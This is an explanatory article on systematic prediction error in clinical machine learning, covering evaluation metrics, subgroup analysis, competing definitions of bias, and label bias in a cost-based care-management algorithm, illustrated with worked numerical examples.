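# Bias in Clinical Machine Learning: Systematic Prediction Error in Vulnerable Patient Groups

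## What does a clinical prediction model do, and how is its error measured?

A clinical prediction model uses what a hospital or clinic already knows about a patient to estimate how likely that patient is to have or develop a disease. The oldest models are short formulas that a doctor can work out by hand. Newer ones use machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the formula to the records of thousands of past patients. Both kinds will be wrong about some people. This becomes a question of fairness when the models repeatedly err in the same direction for patients whom health care already serves badly. Researchers usually call this bias, though they disagree about exactly what the term should cover.

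The main kinds of model in use differ in their inputs and outputs. A risk score takes entries from the patient's record and returns a number. One example is the Deterioration Index, made by Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software to hospitals. An image reader takes a picture. IDx-DR, for example, examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. A large language model takes in text and produces text. One current use is drafting clinical documentation, which Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list alongside summaries, question answering and decision support.

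### From past records to a decision

The Deterioration Index is meant to warn staff that a patient on an ordinary ward is about to become dangerously ill. Epic built it from the records of more than 130,000 hospital stays. Each record supplied inputs, which are the facts available before anything went wrong, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The label was an escalation of care within 12 hours (a move to intensive care, or a call to the rapid response or resuscitation team) or death within 38 hours, according to Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*. Staff decide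 whether to move a patient to intensive care, so the label partly records how people responded to an illness.

Training finds the weights that best predict the label from the inputs. The index is a form of logistic regression. The software multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). It then adjusts the weights until the probabilities are as high as possible for the patients who deteriorated and as low as possible for the rest. (Strictly, the index uses an "ordinal" version, for outcomes ranked by severity, here escalation and then death.) After training, the hospital applies the same weights to patients whose outcomes are not yet known, and the index gives each of them a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes.

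A score affects care only once someone attaches an action to it. At Robert Wood Johnson University Hospital in New Jersey, a committee chose a green alert for scores up to 30, yellow for 31 to 59 and red for 60 or more, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The alerts went to the rapid response team, not to the patient's own doctor or bedside nurse. The hospital's parent system then extended the scheme to ten more hospitals. Rutgers Health reported that among 23,132 high-risk patients, rapid response calls rose from 25.3% of stays before the scheme to 37.5% after it, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Other changes in care over that time may explain part of the fall in deaths, and the researchers credit staff training and the alert system along with the score.

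Choosing the threshold, the score at which staff act, is more a medical judgement than a statistical one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting that up to nine women will have advanced surgery for a benign tumour for every woman who has it for cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable threshold anywhere between 5% and 40%.

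### Random and systematic error

Random error makes a measurement too high about as often as too low. A clinic scale with random error might show a 60 kg patient as 61 kg, then 59.2, then 60.5. Any single reading is a little off, but the average of a hundred readings will be very close to 60.

Now suppose the clinic has a second scale, a wheelchair platform that reads 2 kg low. A wheelchair user who weighs 60 kg comes out at 58 kg. This error is systematic, meaning that it runs in one direction for a group and does not average out over repeated weighings. All of these patients will get too little of any drug dosed by weight. If one patient in twenty uses a wheelchair, the average error across the whole clinic is 0.1 kg, which is too small to seem worth investigating.

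The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, a formula that helps decide who gets a liver transplant, uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well the kidneys work. Women typically have less creatinine than men. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) explain in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* that because the formula applied one standard to both sexes, it tended to understate kidney trouble in women and so lowered their chances of a transplant.

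### Five measures from one table

To measure a model's error, evaluators need patients whose outcomes they already know and whose records were not used to train it. In an invented group of 1,000 hospital patients, 100 deteriorate. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a model that gives only three different scores.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
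| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2.5% | 800 | 20 | 780 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The hospital flags the 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of the 100 who deteriorated, or 80%. The other 20 are missed cases. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, here 120 of 900, or 13%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 of 200, or 40%. A nurse answering an alarm will care most about this figure, because nobody knows yet who is going to deteriorate.

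Accuracy, the share of patients the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of performance when few people have the condition. This model classifies 860 patients correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would classify 900 correctly but miss every case.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. The invented model is perfectly calibrated. Of the patients scored at 20%, 20% deteriorated, and the other two rows match as well. Real models are rarely this accurate in their calibration. When Van Calster and colleagues checked ADNEX on 894 women, they found 23% more cancers than the total expected from the model's probabilities, a systematic error across the whole population.

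The last measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The patient who deteriorated has the higher score in 67,200 of them and the scores tie in 19,600, so the AUROC is (67,200 + 9,800) / 90,000, or 0.86. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the same 894 women for whom its probabilities were too low, which is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the patients. Dividing all the probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at very high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

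The Deterioration Index looks modest on these measures. Byrd and colleagues ran it in eight Midwestern hospitals in 2021 without showing clinicians the scores, so that alerts could not alter the outcomes. Its AUROC was 0.759 when they counted every score and 0.685 when they counted only the highest score of each stay. At a threshold of 37.4, it caught half of the deteriorations, but only 2.1% of the flagged scores were correct. At 68.3, 10% were correct, but sensitivity fell to 7.9%. The index also overstated risk throughout, although this may be partly because the researchers' records did not capture rapid response and resuscitation calls, which were part of the original label.

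*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results from a larger comparison, which tested six warning scores on 362,926 stays in the Yale New Haven hospitals. The index had an AUROC of 0.808, slightly below the 0.829 of the National Early Warning Score, which staff can calculate without a computer. At a moderate threshold, the index's positive predictive value was 6.3%. This is partly because only 4.6% of the stays involved a deterioration, and when a condition is that rare, even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms. These results don't contradict the fall in deaths in New Jersey, where a mediocre score combined with a team that responded quickly may still have been better than the previous system.

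### The same table, split in two

The 1,000 invented patients fall into two subgroups, 800 in Group A and 200 in Group B. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 10% in both. In Group B, the model gave ten patients a 60% risk of deteriorating, and seven of them did. It gave another ten a 20% risk, and three deteriorated. It gave the remaining 180 a 2.5% risk, and ten deteriorated. The other patients in the first table are in Group A.

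| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Deteriorated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Deteriorations expected from the scores | 87.5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Flagged, and deteriorated | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Flagged, but did not deteriorate | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 88% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6% | 13% |
| Positive predictive value | 39% | 50% | 40% |
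| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The overall sensitivity of 80% was true, and it hid the fact that the model misses half of the deteriorating patients in Group B. That group has a fifth of the patients and half of the missed cases. The perfect calibration was an accident of addition too: the scores run slightly high for Group A and far too low for Group B, where 20 patients deteriorated against an expected 12.5. This is the wheelchair scale again. Yet positive predictive value is better in Group B, and a reviewer who looked at nothing else would conclude that the model served those patients well. (Measures can conflict in this way even in a model that nobody could improve.)

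Subgroup evaluation means reporting a model's performance separately for each group. When Byrd and colleagues did this for the Deterioration Index, the results for patients under 60 matched the pattern of Group B. The model's sensitivity for them was 0.56 times its sensitivity for older patients, while its positive predictive value was 1.56 times as high. For American Indian or Alaska Native patients, sensitivity was 0.64 times that for White patients, although the AUROC was no worse. The model therefore ranked these patients against one another no less accurately, but a smaller share of those who deteriorated reached the common threshold. For Black patients, sensitivity was 1.21 times that for White patients.

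The reliability of such ratios depends on the number of cases behind them. The figure for American Indian or Alaska Native patients is based on only 33 stays in which a patient deteriorated, and the researchers call their subgroup results exploratory. In the invented table, Group B has only 20 cases, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A frailty model in *Development and Internal Validation of an Electronic Medical Record–Based Machine Learning Model* had a sensitivity of 0.848 for Indigenous patients and 0.874 for others, but the range of uncertainty for Indigenous patients was 0.784 to 0.911, which includes the figure for others, so the gap may be systematic or may be due to chance.

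Estimates of a model's performance are more reliable for larger groups. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a model that predicts death within 30 days for intensive care patients, with an overall AUROC of 0.897. The AUROC was 0.853 among the 1,840 patients aged 80 or older, who were also the most likely to die, and 0.955 among those under 50. Some subgroup evaluations find little difference between groups. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* reports that the trial of IDx-DR found no significant effect of race, ethnicity or sex on the system's performance.

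Many developers never check whether a model's error differs between patient groups. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of machine learning models that identify diseases from electronic records, in which only 5% of the studies assessed fairness. Epic did not report the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex when Byrd's group tested it. Even researchers who study fairness tend to examine the same few characteristics. Of the 467 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 56% considered race or ethnicity, 52% sex or gender, and 30% age. Even fewer considered income, language or education.

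### Vulnerable patients, disparity and inequity

In this field, "vulnerable" describes a group's circumstances more than its biology, and it covers patients whose position in society has long been associated with worse health or worse care. *Writing about health inequality* (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a common checklist, PROGRESS-Plus, which includes place of residence, race, occupation, sex, religion, education and socioeconomic status. It also adds age, disability, immigration status, insurance and sexual orientation where they are relevant. Such disadvantage can affect a model through its data, because people who struggle to get care have sparser records. But evaluators have to establish vulnerability and poor model performance separately. The Deterioration Index, for example, had its largest shortfall in sensitivity among patients under 60, whom few people would call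 vulnerable.

A health disparity is a difference in health or care between groups, whatever its cause, and a health inequity is a disparity that is avoidable and unfair. For example, Gao and colleagues note that multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men. This is a disparity, but calling any difference an inequity also requires evidence about its causes and a judgement about fairness. *An intersectionality framework for identifying relevant covariates in health equity research* gives a narrower definition of disparity, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, that includes only preventable differences.

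## When does an error count as a bias?

Researchers disagree about the meaning of "bias" even more than about "disparity". Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design?*, found no standard definition in AI research and listed four published ones. Nima Kordzadeh and Maryam Ghasemaghaei use the word for outputs that benefit or disadvantage some groups more than others "without a justified reason". Matthew Hanna's group uses it for "systematic and unfair favoritism or prejudice". Burak Koçak's group uses it for systematic error that moves a prediction away from the truth and may harm some or all patients. Panch, Mattie and Atun (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias*, use the term only for algorithms that make existing inequities worse.

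Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that these definitions all imply a moral judgement. That is less clear for Koçak's definition, since an error can harm every patient equally without being unfair to anyone in particular. Other definitions in use contain no moral judgement.

### Five definitions

In statistics, bias is the average prediction minus the average true value. In an example from *Trustworthy AI for radar vital signs*, a system's predictions averaged 105.24 and the reference values averaged 100.00, so the bias was +5.24. The wheelchair scale has this kind of error. It can occur even if nobody has treated anyone badly, and it can affect all patients equally.

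Roller, Hahn and colleagues (2025) define bias in *One Size Fits None* as a disparity in a model's performance between subgroups of patients. Under this definition, a disparity counts as bias whatever its cause. Many of the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed likewise treat a difference in performance as evidence of bias.

Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, call any difference in predictions between groups a bias. They deliberately don't specify the kind of difference, so it could be different scores for two otherwise identical patients, or more errors or worse calibration in one group. They use "disparity" only for differences in health or quality of care that result from a disadvantage such as poverty. The distinction is useful because one can occur without the other. A hospital could use an accurate model in a way that widened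 a disparity, while a badly biased model would have no effect on health if nobody used it.

Aquino, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, combine the statistical and social meanings of bias by defining algorithmic bias as systematic error that unfairly advantages or disadvantages some people. Hanna's definition also combines them. So, roughly, does that of Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), who drew up international recommendations with more than 350 contributors. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, they define bias as a "systematic deviation from objectivity or neutrality" and add that it can reflect differences between groups that have no clinically relevant cause. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026)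 also exempts differences that have a relevant operational reason. This exemption is much wider, because a hospital can find an operational reason for almost any difference.

Panch and colleagues give the narrowest definition, under which an algorithm must be in use and must compound an existing inequity. To show how hard it is to set a standard of fairness, they give the example of a search engine on which women made up 11% of the image results for "CEO" when 20% of American chief executives were women. A statistician would object to the nine-point gap but would be satisfied with a figure of 20%, even though the results would still reproduce the inequality between men and women among chief executives.

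How people define bias affects what they think they ought to do about it. Aquino and colleagues interviewed 72 people involved with medical AI, including clinicians, regulators and developers. Most thought bias was a problem. A few denied that it was a problem in their own field or country, including a clinician who argued that "a rib fracture is a rib fracture" whatever the patient's race. Others accepted that bias existed but thought AI was no worse than biased doctors. Some of these, mainly developers and entrepreneurs, said that the bias was unintentional and that they therefore had no duty to correct it. That argument works only if bias means prejudice. Drukker, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* that an institution can disadvantage a social group when its staff simply follow existing rules.

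### Three invented cases

Suppose a health system uses a model to predict each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the coming year. Patients with the highest scores get home visits from a nurse, and there are too few nurses to visit everyone who would benefit.

In the first case, the model is less accurate for patients over 80, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with 0.80 for younger patients. However, it is well calibrated in both groups. Among patients over 80, for example, the average predicted risk is 30%, and 30% have an emergency admission.

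In the second case, the model underestimates risk in uninsured patients. Their average score is 10%, but 15% have an emergency admission. For insured patients, both figures are 10%.

In the third case, the health system adds five percentage points to the score of everyone in a poor rural district that has long had too few doctors. The average score there is 15%, but 10% of residents have an emergency admission. Elsewhere, both figures are 10%.

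| Bias means... | Over-80s | Uninsured patients | Rural district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction minus truth | No (0 points) | Yes (−5 points) | Yes (+5 points) |
| Any gap in performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Any difference in predictions | Yes | Yes, in calibration | Yes |
| Systematic and unfair error that disadvantages a group | Depends on the cause | Yes | Depends on whether the favour is justified |
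| Error that compounds an existing inequity | Only if the over-80s already get worse care | Yes | No |

Every definition counts the errors for uninsured patients as bias, but the definitions disagree about the other two groups. Under the statistical definition, the model is not biased against the over-80s, because its errors for them cancel out, while the five points given to the rural district are the same kind of error as the five points withheld from the uninsured. Defining bias as any gap in performance would include all three cases. However, it would also include a model that nobody could improve, since emergency admissions at the age of 85 may simply be harder to predict.

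The definition that Wang and colleagues use counts the error for uninsured patients as bias only because it includes calibration. Insured and uninsured patients have the same average score, so a reviewer who compared only average scores would find no difference. The averages should have differed, and uninsured patients lose visits because they don't.

If an error has to be unfair to count as a bias, measuring it is not enough, because fairness also depends on the error's cause and on how the score is used. If the model does badly for patients over 80 because the developers had little data on them, the developers could have looked for more. If these patients' illnesses are simply harder to predict, the error is less unfair. When high scores give patients access to a nurse, an uninsured patient whose score is too low misses out on that help. If high scores led to something patients wanted to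 avoid, the same error would benefit that patient.

### Bias and fairness as separate problems

*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) distinguishes algorithmic bias from unfairness. It defines algorithmic bias as faults of model design, data or sampling that may make a model perform worse in a subgroup. Fairness, in the paper's view, is a concern only in "polar" decisions, where a patient would always prefer to be at one end of the scale. For example, a patient waiting for a scarce organ would want a high score, and a patient whom doctors might commit to hospital involuntarily would want a low one. Many medical decisions are not polar. When a patient is deciding whether to take a statin to prevent heart disease, both patient and doctor want an accurate score. An unbiased model is therefore enough for the statin decision, but allocating organs or nurses also requires a judgement about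 who should get them.

Performance measures cannot supply that judgement, because they conflict. In an example from Paulus and Kent, a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two groups, but the base rate is 20% in one group and 30% in the other. A flagged patient then has a 50% chance of having the condition in the first group and a 63% chance in the second. Making that chance 50% in both groups would raise the second group's false positive rate to about 39%. If every gap in performance counts as a bias, then any imperfect model is biased when the base rates differ.

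This distinction is harder to apply in practice, because the same score can be used for both kinds of decision. Paulus and Kent concede that the same equations for kidney function can guide both drug doses, where accuracy is what matters, and priority for a transplant. The rural district has the same problem. Five extra points bring its patients more nurse visits, which may be fair. But if their doctors also consult the score before prescribing a drug that prevents admissions but can cause serious bleeding, the extra points will lead some patients to take the drug when they should not, and will have harmed them.

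### Biases that may be equitable

Pot, Kieusseyan and Prainsack (2021), in *Not all biases are bad*, would probably have some sympathy for the extra points. They treat bias as any systematic distortion of data, algorithms or human judgement, and then ask whether it is just. A bias is inequitable if it comes from, or leads to, discrimination or an unjust distribution of goods such as health care. It is unproblematic if it makes care more equitable, or at least no less so. In their examples, developers might deliberately over-represent economically deprived patients in a dataset to make up for past neglect, or add extra patients with dark skin to a collection of images for detecting skin disease, because some colour contrasts are harder to see on dark skin.

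They also doubt that anyone can say in general what an unbiased dataset would look like. Perhaps it should match the hospital's patients, or the population of the surrounding area if the hospital treats mostly wealthy people. Neither would help with a rare disease, because a dataset could include everyone who has the disease and still be too small to train a reliable model.

*Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* takes the opposite position, that biased AI is "by definition unfair". The dispute is partly about what "bias" means. The guidance defines it as systematic underperformance, whereas Pot and colleagues defend deliberate biases in the make-up of the data. A developer may need an unbalanced set of images to build a model that works equally well on all skin.

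Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, go further and accept that a model may itself favour one group in order to reduce an existing disparity. Here the disagreement is real. Somewhere outside the rural district is a patient who is just as ill and loses a visit because of the five points. Calling the bias equitable is no answer to that patient, who could reasonably want evidence that people in the district need the visits more. (What makes a difference unjust is a question for a later section.)

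### Error against which truth?

Most of these ideas can be combined by defining bias as unfair, systematic error in predictions for vulnerable groups. This definition is serviceable, but it leaves open several questions that anyone applying it has to settle.

The first is what the error is measured against. In the invented case, 15% of uninsured patients had an emergency admission. Suppose instead that 15% became ill enough to need one, but a third of them stayed at home for fear of the bill. The records now show admissions for 10%, the model predicts 10%, and a statistician who checks one against the other finds a bias of zero. The patients are as ill as before. (An algorithm that predicted costs correctly while understating illness, the subject of the next section, is a real example.)

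Paulus and Kent describe a harder case, in which intensive care doctors may use a predicted risk of death to help decide whether further treatment is futile. If some hospitals give worse care or stop treatment sooner, more of their patients die, and a model trained on data from many hospitals will assign a higher risk to the kinds of patients those hospitals treat. Doctors may then withdraw treatment from such patients earlier, which adds more deaths to the data used to train the next model. Paulus and Kent argue that the right standard is mortality under ideal care. No hospital has records of that, so calculating the error requires assumptions about what better care would have achieved.

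The records used to judge a model's predictions are sometimes wrong. One of the models that Roller and colleagues tested sorts emergency patients by urgency, and a manual check of its German data found that about 30% of the urgency labels were false. Even accurate records can hide bias. Drukker and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to predict admission to intensive care from a hospital's past admissions. If the hospital was biased in whom it admitted, the model will reproduce that bias, and its biased predictions will be counted as correct because they match the hospital's records.

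### How large, and how consistent?

One way to decide whether an error is a systematic bias is to check whether the 95% confidence interval for the average error, roughly the range of values that the data make plausible, excludes zero. *A comparative analysis of artificial intelligence generated 3d facial models* applies this test to the differences between the points that software marks on a face and their true positions.

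Whether an error counts as systematic under this rule depends heavily on the number of patients. If a hospital has 100 uninsured patients and 15 have an emergency admission, the interval for the true rate runs from 8% to 22%. This includes the predicted 10%, so the hospital cannot call the error systematic. With 400 patients and 60 admissions, the interval is 11.5% to 18.5%, which excludes 10%, so the hospital can call the error systematic. With 100,000 patients, an error of just half a percentage point would count as systematic even though it would hardly change anyone's care, because the rule tests only whether chance could explain the error.

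Roller and colleagues compared how well a model predicts deaths among White, Hispanic and Black patients in an American intensive care unit. They used AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which summarises a model's positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity. It was 0.62 for White patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients and 0.45 for Black patients. The Hispanic and Black results differed from the White result by similar amounts, but when the researchers repeatedly resampled the patients to check for chance, only the difference between White and Black patients was significant. Hispanic patients made up 3% of the data and Black patients 9%.

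Even the significant result needs careful interpretation, because AUPRC tends to be lower in groups where fewer people die. Random scores produce an AUPRC equal to the death rate, which was 9% among Black patients and 13% overall. AUROC, which does not depend on the death rate, was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients, a much smaller gap than in AUPRC.

Huang and colleagues warn that a model that appears unbiased in one setting, such as one hospital, may be biased in another. Of the 12 studies of racial bias they reviewed, eight found bias, two did not, and two tested corrections without a baseline. Nine of the 12 used only one measure of fairness, and the measure varied between studies, so these counts are weak evidence of how common bias is.

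None of the five definitions sets a minimum number of patients or sites. The right number probably depends on the claim. If a model underestimates risk for uninsured patients in only one hospital, those patients still lose their visits, and the hospital has enough reason to act. But a critic would need results from several hospitals to claim that the model is biased wherever it is used.

### Which groups count?

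Limiting the definition of bias to vulnerable groups leaves out some large errors, such as the Deterioration Index's errors in patients under 60. It also requires a list of vulnerable groups, and researchers mostly use the groups that the law protects. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 66 (90%) used demographic characteristics as group labels, and nearly all of those characteristics were legally protected. Sex appeared in 49 studies, race or ethnicity in 47 and age in 26. Only 14 studies (19%) used socioeconomic characteristics, including six that used insurance and five that used income, and ten (14%) used clinical ones. None used limited English or disability, although disability is a protected characteristic. The search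 covered one database and required the phrase "bias mitigation", so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field.

Checking for bias only across legally protected groups can also give false reassurance. Mahamadou and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a breast-screening system cleared by the US regulator performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age but did worse on some kinds of image and disease.

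To find groups in another way, they asked 28 patients, clinicians and developers at Stanford Health Care about three AI tools. The interviews produced 11 groups at possible risk:

- LabAlert predicts when a repeat laboratory test will show little change, so that doctors can skip it. One clinician worried about patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed, who need several days of monitoring even if their results look stable. Another mentioned patients on dialysis, whose results fluctuate.
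- HeartRead searches heart tracings for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about one person in 500. A developer pointed to young Black athletes, in whom a tracing that would suggest the disease in someone of northern European ancestry can be normal.
- SendOff predicts readmission within 30 days, to help staff choose which patients get support after discharge. Interviewees named patients with limited English, patients who were homeless, uninsured or short of money, and patients from outside Stanford.

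These worries are informed, but for the most part nobody had measured the errors. One exception came from a developer, who said that earlier versions of SendOff had done worse for frail patients and those with diabetes or mental illness. Some of the worries are about what Wang and colleagues call a disparity rather than a bias, because they do not concern prediction error. For example, a patient who cannot read the discharge instructions may return to hospital even if SendOff estimated the risk perfectly.

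Alderman and colleagues want developers to identify groups with a known or suspected link to differing health outcomes in the tool's intended use, and they do not recommend a fixed list. The relevant groups would therefore vary by tool and country. For example, caste may matter in South Asia, and a rural-urban divide may matter in parts of Africa.

Even when researchers agree on a characteristic to compare, its categories can leave people out. In a Spanish study of hearing loss that Arias-Duart and colleagues examined, the standard list of occupations had no entry for homemakers. When the researchers added one, it covered 35% of the women and none of the men. Without that category, a comparison by occupation could not have shown how a model performed for homemakers.

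Young Black athletes are an intersectional group, meaning one defined by several characteristics. *FairLogue* (2026) argues for examining such groups because comparing patients on one characteristic at a time may miss compounding disadvantages. In the intensive care data, AUPRC was 0.57 for women, 0.45 for Black patients and 0.36 for Black women, although the last figure is based on fewer deaths than the others.

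The number of groups grows quickly when patient characteristics are combined. Four age bands, two sexes, five racial categories and four types of insurance make 160 combinations. If 10,000 patients were spread evenly, each combination would have about 60 people and, at a base rate of 10%, six cases. Testing every group at the 5% significance level would also flag about eight of them by chance, even if the model had no bias. Software can search for badly served groups automatically, but small samples and false positives remain a problem. This is a practical argument for starting with a few groups that clinicians and patients have a specific reason to worry about, as the Stanford interviewees did.

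## How can a model predict costs correctly and still understate illness?

A model trained on hospital admissions will understate the illness of people who stay at home because they fear the bill. A commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care had a similar problem. It predicted how much each patient would cost and was about equally accurate for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

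Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial model works. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the score's inputs, label and outputs alongside the patients' medical records, so they could trace the cause of the gap as well as measure it. They did not name the product, but *Government Technology* identified it as Impact Pro, developed by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

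### Who qualified for extra care

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were insured, 71% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Each year the software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race. The hospital used the scores to select patients for a care management programme, which offers patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, the system prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

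At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Compared with White patients who had the same score, Black patients also had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier research, the team calculated that these gaps imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

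Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To estimate what the share would have been without the gap, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. Both figures are shares of the selected group, not a Black patient's chance of being selected. A better model could not be expected to reach 46.5%, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have and gave no places to sicker White patients below the threshold.

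### Equal costs, unequal illness

Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A reviewer who checked the score against costs, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. Among patients with the same specific conditions, they cost $1,144 less. The overall averages don't show this gap because Black patients had more illness and so cost more in total ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

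Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the study was insured. The researchers point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, child care and time off work, and to how Black patients and the health system interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those assigned a Black doctor were significantly more likely to take up the recommended preventive care. The researchers could not determine how much of the $1,801 gap each cause explained.

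### The mechanism in symbols

Let X stand for the inputs from last year's claims, C for a patient's cost this year and H for the patient's illness this year, which the researchers measured mainly by counting active chronic conditions. The score, R, is an estimate of E[C | X], the average cost of patients with inputs X. The programme needs E[H | X], the average illness of those patients. Equal calibration for cost means that

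E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White],

which was roughly true. Equal calibration for illness means that

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

which was false.

Suppose that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the same score, $8,000, to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Black patients are therefore 1.25 times as ill as White patients with the same score. At the real threshold, the ratio was 1.26. More generally, if cost is k times illness, then illness at a score of R is R/k, which is higher in the group with the lower k. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts cost without error.

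Cost is a proxy label, meaning that it stands in for the true target, illness. If the cost for a given level of illness varied from patient to patient but in the same way in both groups, cost would be a noisy measure of illness but would favour neither group. Label bias arises when the gap between the proxy label and the true target differs between groups.

Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because the software used last year's costs as an input, and someone who received little care last year will probably receive little this year. If the number of conditions were the only input, and the two groups were equally common at every number, the model would learn the average rate of $1,800 per condition and give everyone with five conditions a score of $9,000. Black patients with that score would cost $8,000 and White patients $10,000. The score would be wrong about cost in both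 groups, but it would rank patients correctly by illness. A developer who checked only the costs might add race as an input to fix the error, which would create the bias against sick Black patients.

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, found much the same thing in a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team released, which imitates the original records. They trained a model to predict cost without using race. Among patients with the same score, White patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model equalized costs at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions. Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen (2025), in *Medicine After Death*, likewise warn that fairness tools can lead developers to the wrong correction when the labels are biased.

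The problem extends to inputs other than race. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that adding inputs to a model trained on a proxy label can make its predictions of the true target worse. Its main example comes from criminal justice, where rearrest is the proxy for reoffending. In health care, distance from a clinic might have this effect. People who live far away may use less care, so including distance would improve cost predictions by lowering these people's scores, even though they are no healthier than anyone else.

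### When evaluators can detect label bias

Mhasawade and colleagues also showed how an evaluator can detect label bias. By their test, a label that results from illness, as cost does, is biased if a patient's group still helps predict it once the illness is known. Cost differs by $1,801 between groups with the same number of chronic conditions, so it fails the test, provided that count measures illness fairly. The test is reversed for a label that comes before the target. Blood pressure, for example, would be a biased label for later strokes if two groups with the same blood pressure had different rates of stroke.

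Nobody can run the first test directly, because no dataset contains a patient's true state of health, but an evaluator can check the score against a second proxy. Under the paper's assumptions, if that proxy is an unbiased result of illness, a calibration gap against it implies a gap against true illness. A noisy proxy can hide a gap, so finding none does not rule one out. In a simulation of 10,000 records, a model trained on a biased label looked equally calibrated for both groups when the researchers checked it against that label. Checking it against two unbiased proxies revealed a gap, which was smaller for the noisier proxy.

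The method therefore needs at least one unbiased proxy, and someone must know enough about how the data were produced to identify it. When costs and chronic conditions suggest different levels of illness, no one can tell from the data alone which is misleading. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open whether anyone can identify a biased proxy without an unbiased one for comparison.

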